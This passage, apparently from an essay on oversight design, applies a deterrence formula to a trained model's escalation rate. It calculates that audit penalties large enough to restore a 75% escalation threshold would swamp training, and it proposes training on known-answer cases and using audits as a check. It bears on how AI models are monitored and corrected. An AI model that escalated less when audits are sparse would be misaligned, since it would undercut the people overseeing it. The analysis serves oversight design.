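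The formula also applies to the trained model, and gives its 25% condition when G is 1, F is 3 and auditors recognise every error. But a fine can't deter a model, so audit results affect it only if developers use them in training. At ten audits a day, restoring the 75% threshold would require a penalty of 363 points for each error found, and a handful of these penalties would dominate the training. To avoid this, developers can teach the model when to escalate using cases whose answers they already know, where they can penalise every error, and keep the audits for checking whether the training worked.
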